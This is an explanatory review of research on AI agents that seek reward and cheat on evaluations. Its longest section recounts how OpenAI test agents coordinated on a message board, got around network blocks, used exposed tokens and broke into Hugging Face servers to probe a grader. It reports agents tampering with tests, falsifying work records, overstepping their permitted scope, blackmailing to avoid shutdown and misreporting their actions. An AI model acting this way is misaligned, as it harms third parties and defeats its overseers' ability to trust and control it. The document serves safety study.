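The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports for a regulator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues describe a simpler case with no fake documents. When a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

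These results suggest that reinforcement learning made o3 care more about its score, but they do not show why it cared. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for any behaviour that depends on what a model believes the grader rewards. The term covers both schemers, which please the grader only as a means to another goal, and reward-seekers in the narrower sense.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. Most of the tasks were short, and the rise was weaker and less consistent in two of the four main coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo 3's training never made it attend to its grader. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times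 before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the documents did not suit it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, when the amount of computing stays the same. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods.

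Some arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can earn reward in only ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, so it can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, though it needs more variety the rarer it is at the start.

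If this is right, a developer who adds many new kinds of task may remove narrow tricks but strengthen the general motive behind cheating. Fixing loopholes one at a time would then have little effect on that motive.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with a weakness in the scoring. Both models had learned to pass by altering the tests. When the researchers measured a choice between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. If the models had learned only to alter tests, their beliefs about a grader's taste in code should have mattered no more than before.

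Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to absorb the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned more openly about reward. The fake documents mentioned none of the exploits the models had learned. So learning to cheat on tests had made both models more responsive to graders in general, although the change was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which suggests the effect varies between models.

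In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can make them misbehave more widely, as Højmark and colleagues recount. After learning to reward hack, models acted worse on prompts unlike those in their training. One explanation is that the reward teaches a model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. A model that has learned to set aside the developer's wishes in programming tasks may do so elsewhere.

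This explanation also suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model still cheats, but it no longer disobeys its instructions by doing so. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly reduces the spread, although models can still generalise in undesirable ways. Inoculation aims to change what a model learns from cheating, but the cheating is still rewarded, so inoculation would do little by itself to stop an agent from using the same exploit on a similar task.

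### Whether training can remove the tendency

The o3 results show why penalising out-of-scope actions during training could appear to fix the problem when it has not. The late version of the model broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who began to grade honesty might see a similar improvement and conclude that the model had become honest, when it might have learned only that this grader checks for honesty.

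Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of this problem from Schoen and colleagues, who found that training a model not to scheme generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Teaching a model why an action is wrong may work better than penalising the action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can advance its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%.

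In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice. Training on these examples matched the direct approach's best result, a rate of about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader test of the model's behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on artificial dilemmas, almost never used blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

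Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. With a large set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that stage used environments designed to encourage harmless behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether the benefits would survive thousands of tasks that reward break-ins. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, rather than from rewards for bad behaviour. They do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in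 environments that encourage it, and they argue that developers also have to make rewards consistent with the behaviour they want.

OpenAI is adding examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties to the early stages of training. During reinforcement learning, it plans to use additional reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a run. These measures could make a workaround score worse than an honest failure, which would reverse the incentive in the example of the impossible task. However, a workaround that the reward models miss would still earn the reward, so imperfect detection could favour agents that hide their workarounds.

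In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI reports that it is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also stays within its authorised scope more often, but that its chain of thought is harder to monitor. The better scores could mean that the model is less inclined to leave its task, or that it has learned more about what its graders check. Reviews of written reasoning helped OpenAI find the rise in probing and cheating during earlier training, but they may be less able to reveal a similar rise in a model like Astra.

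## Grader exploitation: how often agents cheat to pass

Agents cheat in evaluations as well as in training. Published rates range from zero to more than 75%, depending heavily on the test and on what the testers count as cheating.

### From stored answers to other people's machines

The mildest cheating affects only the agent's own answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a task in which the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent skipped the intended computation and made up a constant that gave a result starting with those six characters, and the grader accepted it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a cruder case in its records. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of a program's internal checks fail, and it switched off the check instead.

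An agent can also look up someone else's solution. CAISI gave models puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player must find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 searched the internet for a competitor's write-up of one puzzle and submitted the flag it found there.

Other agents target the grading software. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used trial submissions on one task to extract information about the hidden tests. On another task, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

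In the furthest-reaching attempts, agents target machines outside the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible for any model to solve. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, one model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

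### The AI Security Institute's study

That attempt was the starkest case in a study AISI published in July 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, models carry out a series of attacks on a simulated computer system to find a flag. Hacking is allowed, but each task has rules about what a model may attack and how. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly disallowed, and reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The model does not have to intend to deceive. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

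A language model monitored each run by reading the agent's reasoning and actions and flagging any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI also tested it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

AISI presented the rates in a chart. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

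| Model | Developer | Runs with detected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance alone could move each rate by two or three percentage points in either direction, so the differences among the three OpenAI models may be noise. The gap between the developers, about 12.7% of runs for OpenAI's models and 8.4% for Anthropic's, is less likely to be due to chance. But the monitor had less written reasoning to examine for some models, so it may have missed more of their cheating.

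AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. It concludes that the rate depends substantially on how a model is trained, including its alignment training, and not just on its capability. Even if more capable models cheat equally often, they may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

Common kinds of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for answers. Some models tried more than one method in a single run. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's tended to bypass sandbox restrictions.

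AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Models that acknowledged an action often described it as allowed.

Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action.

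### How cheating distorts a measurement

METR ran into the same problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. According to Transformer, METR's test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. METR published the result for each way of handling those attempts.

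| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a much wider gap than the roughly tenfold one Transformer reported. The middle estimate is so uncertain because the model cheated in every attempt at several of METR's most informative long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for those tasks.

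METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

### CAISI's search of older transcripts

In late 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations, which covered models up to GPT-5, for cheating it had missed. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three language models read each transcript along with the task's intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, and rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI kept findings with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every reported success. Hamin and Edelman report the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

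| Test | What the agent should do | How agents cheated | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Looked up flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Attack a server through a particular flaw | Crashed the server in some other way | 4.8% |

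These rates are far lower than AISI's, partly because the models are older and partly because CAISI counted only cheating that produced a pass. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI ran on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, some in most of their attempts, and no guess worked. Models also edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores those files before scoring. The 4.8% on CVE-Bench came largely from a few tasks with loopholes that several different models found. A count of successful cheats therefore depends as much on how well the testers secured the test as on the models.

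### Tests that tempt agents to cheat

Some researchers plant opportunities to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine agents on tasks in ten categories, most of which contain a clue that leads to a reference answer. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the clue does not.

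The average rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The rates are high partly because honest work cannot pass some of these tasks. In a jigsaw task, for example, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. Another test, *BAITBENCH* (2026), plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57% of their decisions.

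How often a model cheats also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from the company's own agent software to a general-purpose alternative, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, not a fixed trait of the model.

Luo and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, audited 3,810 passing runs on ordinary benchmarks for cheating. They confirmed a case only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it knowingly chose to, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed case rose among OpenAI's models from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 24% for Claude Opus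 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Most of the cheating was copying the official fix from the project's stored history. Luo and colleagues warn that they did not hold access to that history or to the internet constant across models, so the recent falls in cheating may not reflect better behaviour. But *CheatBench* also includes a software category in which cheating means looking for the existing fix, and GPT-6 Astra did not cheat there either. The same model cheated in 90% of mathematical research tasks and in all the tedious calculations it had to do without code. OpenAI may have largely stopped the model from copying software fixes without removing its general willingness to cheat.

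The rise among earlier models seems to conflict with AISI's finding that cheating does not follow capability, but AISI compared models from a few successive releases, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are further apart. Phan and colleagues also found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than three recent models did, and used a smaller share of those they found. Greater ability thus seems to help agents find opportunities to cheat, and training seems to affect whether they take them.

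Agents can also cheat by inventing a result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of 97 tasks in which Claude Opus and Sonnet reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs. In most of these cases, the agent gave a value that matched the reference answer but appeared in nothing it had run or read.

### Reward hacking in small text games

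Outside researchers can't rerun the training of leading models, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the problem on a small scale. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine simple games from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. A language model played the agent and received each grid as text. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. The two rewards can differ in five of the games. The other four test whether the agent copes with hazards and changed conditions.

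The prompts showed the models the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal. Four models played 100 episodes of each game, with at most 50 moves per episode. In a gardening game, the agent can water tomatoes or tamper with its own view so that they all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 in this game and a hidden reward of 3.4. In a boat race that rewards passing arrows in the right direction, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead and earned a hidden reward of 48.4, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini.

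Not every gap between the rewards shows an agent exploiting a loophole. In one game, the agent should always avoid a shortcut, but is punished for taking it only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut with and without the supervisor, so they were not saving it for when they were unsupervised. Good scores can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a game about accepting interruption, but only because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect.

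Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO on the observed reward alone. Before training, they scored close to the minimum and had no such gap between the two rewards. After training on the boat race, the two largest models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, out of a possible 50 or so. In the supervisor game, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward rose to about 25, but its observed reward reached about 40.

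Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this outcome but did not prevent it. The models found the nearest source of reward so quickly that they never tried a full lap, and training therefore had no laps to reinforce.

### Misunderstood rules and broken ones

A model can hardly be said to cheat at a boat race if it doesn't know the goal. To test whether this explained Qwen3-235B-Instruct's poor performance, Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told the goal. Not knowing the goal therefore explained only part of the failure.

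Real evaluations also have vague rules. CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it never told models that they couldn't look up Cybench flags or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. Another rule was too broad because it banned looking up any additional information about a flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. CAISI has since rewritten these instructions. Its definition of cheating, given in the review's *Background*, depends on what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood. CAISI's cheating rates are therefore weak evidence that models knowingly break rules.

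Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how often agents cheat. In a chess test where agents could secretly consult a chess program, the prompt originally said that the test measured their ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do unaided. When Phan and colleagues changed this to chess ability "with other players", cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1, in 20 games per condition. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts in *CheatBench* reduced GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%.

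These results fit the view that agents often misjudge what people expect of them. But a warning can also suggest that someone is checking, as Phan and colleagues point out. In the pass/fail model, the warning might correct the agent's understanding of the rules or raise c, the penalty the agent attaches to breaking them, and the fall in cheating would look the same in either case.

An explicit rule against cheating leaves less room for misunderstanding. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat to pass it. They could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, although the rule against cheating still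 applied. They may have taken the added sentence as permission. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule about what made a solution valid reduced reward hacking by only six percentage points.

Some agents wrote down the rule before breaking it, which is the clearest evidence that they did not misunderstand it. In one *CheatBench* task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checker rejected seven attempts, the model found a colleague's submission. It reasoned that it should not look at the file because using it would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened the file in its next action. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and go ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, questioned whether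 one action would violate the rules and then chose a different prohibited one.

Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern across many runs. Agents cheated in 75% of the runs in which they said they suspected someone was testing their honesty, and in 62% of the others. An agent that suspects a file is bait has at least some idea that it should not use the file.

It is uncertain how often agents knowingly break a rule, because many cheat without writing any reasoning about it. Luo and colleagues found high rates of cheating on SWE-Bench Pro, counting only cases with evidence that the agent chose its method deliberately, but an agent can deliberately copy a fix while believing that this is allowed. The distinction matters most to developers, because clearer instructions can help an agent that has misread the rules. Claude Opus 5, however, had already stated the relevant limit correctly when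 it opened its colleague's file.

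## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also knew which rule they were breaking. OpenAI had given each of them a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To complete the task, an agent only has to break into a target program and retrieve one flag as proof. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions allowed only one specified flaw and said that an agent would fail if it used any other route.

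Wijk and colleagues are two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had written, and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

### Warnings in June

On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took administrator control of OpenAI's internal package service, which agents had been using as a message board since May. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

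On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service. Investigators then discovered the administrator access, and OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old messages. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that, a month before the June alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

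### From one flag to another company's servers

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and intended each to work in isolation. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. The specified flaw could never reveal the flag, because the target program discarded the output of the faulty step. The agent had noticed traces of other agents on the package service, and on the evening of 8 July it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to this new message board, many of them with impossible tasks too.

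The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right flag without breaking into its target. But they had also read the research paper describing the benchmark, which led them to believe that the grader would check the record of each agent's work and reject any flag obtained without breaking in. An agent that had already seen its flag described itself as "poisoned", because the evidence was now in its record. The agents therefore moved on from finding flags to trying to fool the grader.

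On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to an agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them on three possible ways to fool the grader: swapping the target program for an easier one, falsifying the record, and interfering with the grading itself. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied falsified small parts of their own records to test ways of misleading the grader.

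All three plans would be easier with more information about how the grader worked. An agent can't normally observe the grader, because grading starts only after the agent has submitted its answer and stopped. But the shared board let an agent arrange for information to reach the others after its own run had ended. On 11 July, an experiment that did this revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader. Some agents also hoped to learn more from records of other models' attempts at similar tasks, and PHASEONE10841 had found a restricted collection of these on Hugging Face.

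The agents needed the internet to look for such material, but OpenAI had blocked their access. They had already found a way around the block through the package service, and reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July. On 9 July, they took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for a similar benchmark. The application gave them easier internet access and, later, a base for the attack.

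They also needed credentials. PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found 14 working access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. These tokens act like passwords. The agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. They received permission for a few, but many others they wanted remained closed.

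Early on 11 July, 38148c made a Hugging Face server return internal data, including credentials for the company's live systems. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together).

The agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network and its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

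### A check that did not exist

OpenAI had never built the check that the agents feared. Its version of ExploitGym tested only whether the flag was correct, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Most of the campaign therefore did nothing to further even the agents' own goal of passing. By 13 July they had found no general way to fool the grader they imagined, and the data from Hugging Face had not helped them find one.

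The agents' behaviour depended on what they believed about the grader. An agent has almost nothing to gain from a break-in unless it expects the grader to reject its flag. So when an agent can't pass honestly, the threat of a stricter grader may make it go further out of scope instead of giving up.

Some agents pursued even less likely possibilities. The coordinator that had taken over from PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's systems might host the ExploitGym targets, which would have let it install an easier target. It sent agents to look for a connection, though it acknowledged that the systems were probably separate. They found none, and the coordinator appears to have lost interest in the attack.

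One agent had been preparing a further step, an experiment that might have let it pass by tampering with the grader, but decided it was not worth the risk. The agent was more than 90% confident that its flag was already correct, estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases, and thought that the risk of ruining its run might be more than 20%. It dropped the experiment minutes before submitting its answer, and it passed if it submitted the flag it had worked out.

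### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but could not establish which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on containing AI agents, recounts that the company's security software had already combined the early signals into a warning of an attack, but did not rate it serious enough to call the staff on duty.

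Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, an alert revealed that agents were also breaking into OpenAI's research systems. That day they gained administrator control of one cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. One agent solved its assigned problem at 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

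OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. This was how OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI announced this on 21 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

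### How many agents took part

The best-known figures about the incident come from Wijk and colleagues, who had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

| Figure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | A text search for transcripts that mention the board, from 7 to 13 July |
| They sent more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files |
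| About 700 joined the attack | A language model's reading of every transcript, which also counted preparations such as looking for exposed credentials |
| Over 90% of 533 established agents quickly joined | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, some of which may have taken part only briefly |

The 533 agents had already spent hours on a board where most of the discussion was about cheating. The 90% figure therefore shows how readily agents that were already cheating together moved on to something worse, not how likely OpenAI's agents in general were to attack another company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack.

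The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. To test how complete their records were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They identified the likely author of 99, and estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Their account of the agents' reasoning is less certain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, but the first summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators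 asked for a second opinion, another copy of the model replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem.

The investigation also covered only events up to 13 July. It did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although the investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

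### Why agents joined

The number of agents joining the attack peaked between 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, a few hours after 38148c first extracted data from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had a language model list the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined in that hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
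| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model also labeled each agent's main reason, which was the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so small differences between the categories mean little.

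Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them pass. JAN183411, for example, hoped to find the hidden records of earlier agents that had attempted its task, though it knew that another agent had searched one collection and found nothing. It reasoned that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, that it could help others, and that it had a large budget left, so even a small chance of finding something was enough reason to look.

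### OpenAI's account and METR's

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on a "rather narrow testing goal". Its August report likewise says that the agents looked for solutions online instead of doing the task as intended.

Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion in its own analysis, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July and found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets. Because the datasets' names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or the similar benchmark CyberGym, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

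Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The order of events supports this, because the agents had found and confirmed a way to generate the right flags before the attack began. According to METR and Redwood, nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing the grader that they had obtained their flags legitimately (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

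Hugging Face could see which datasets the agents took, but the theft could serve either purpose, because a record of another model's attempt might contain a solution or show how the grader had responded. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, so their account of the main motive is better supported. It does not rule out the other motive, since 89 of the 100 agents were also interested in solutions or records. OpenAI's August report also describes attempts to convince the grader that the agents had not cheated, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

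This difference affects how developers can prevent such attacks. If agents are only looking for solutions, a developer can protect itself by keeping the solutions out of reach. These agents already had their flags, so anything that might describe the grader became a target, including other companies' servers. OpenAI could have removed their uncertainty by telling them exactly how it would grade them, but that would also have revealed that they could cheat just by submitting the flag.

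### What the agents knew and what held them back

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended, and found none that took the attack to be part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These statements show that at least some of the agents understood the limits, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in late July that the models might not have considered their work to be cheating. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't check how clearly it set those limits.

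The agents rarely changed their behaviour after recognising the limit. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents were more restrained than the rest. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused and called the break-in "clearly unethical", according to OpenAI material quoted in *Deviant Machines*. A third found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to because of the ethical risk, but it went on investigating with stolen credentials. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis, told Fortune that the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things".

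The clearest case of restraint came after an agent found login details for an email account in the application it was using without permission. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would amount to manipulating a real researcher, and asked the board for consent. Agent 38148C vetoed the idea for the same reason, and the first agent obeyed. Agent 38148C was apparently the one that had found the exposed tokens and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, so it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company. In the terms of the pass/fail model, it was strongly reluctant to do one kind of harm and only weakly reluctant to do another, and the size of the harm does not seem to explain the difference.

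No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered reporting what was happening. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. In one case, an agent noticed an exposed private key and warned the other agents on the message board instead of telling a human.

The agents also did not try hard to hide from people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about avoiding human attention. The clearest exceptions were some agents that gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions. The overall pattern fits the view that the agents were trying to satisfy a grader, not carrying out a long-term plan against their developer. But the investigators warn that their searches could have missed a few cases that were more serious.

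### Agents that gave up their own chance of passing

Some of the agents' research into the grader put them at risk of failing the test. For example, an agent had to break its own target to test whether the system would replace it with an easier one. If no replacement arrived, the agent would have nothing left to attack and would almost certainly fail.

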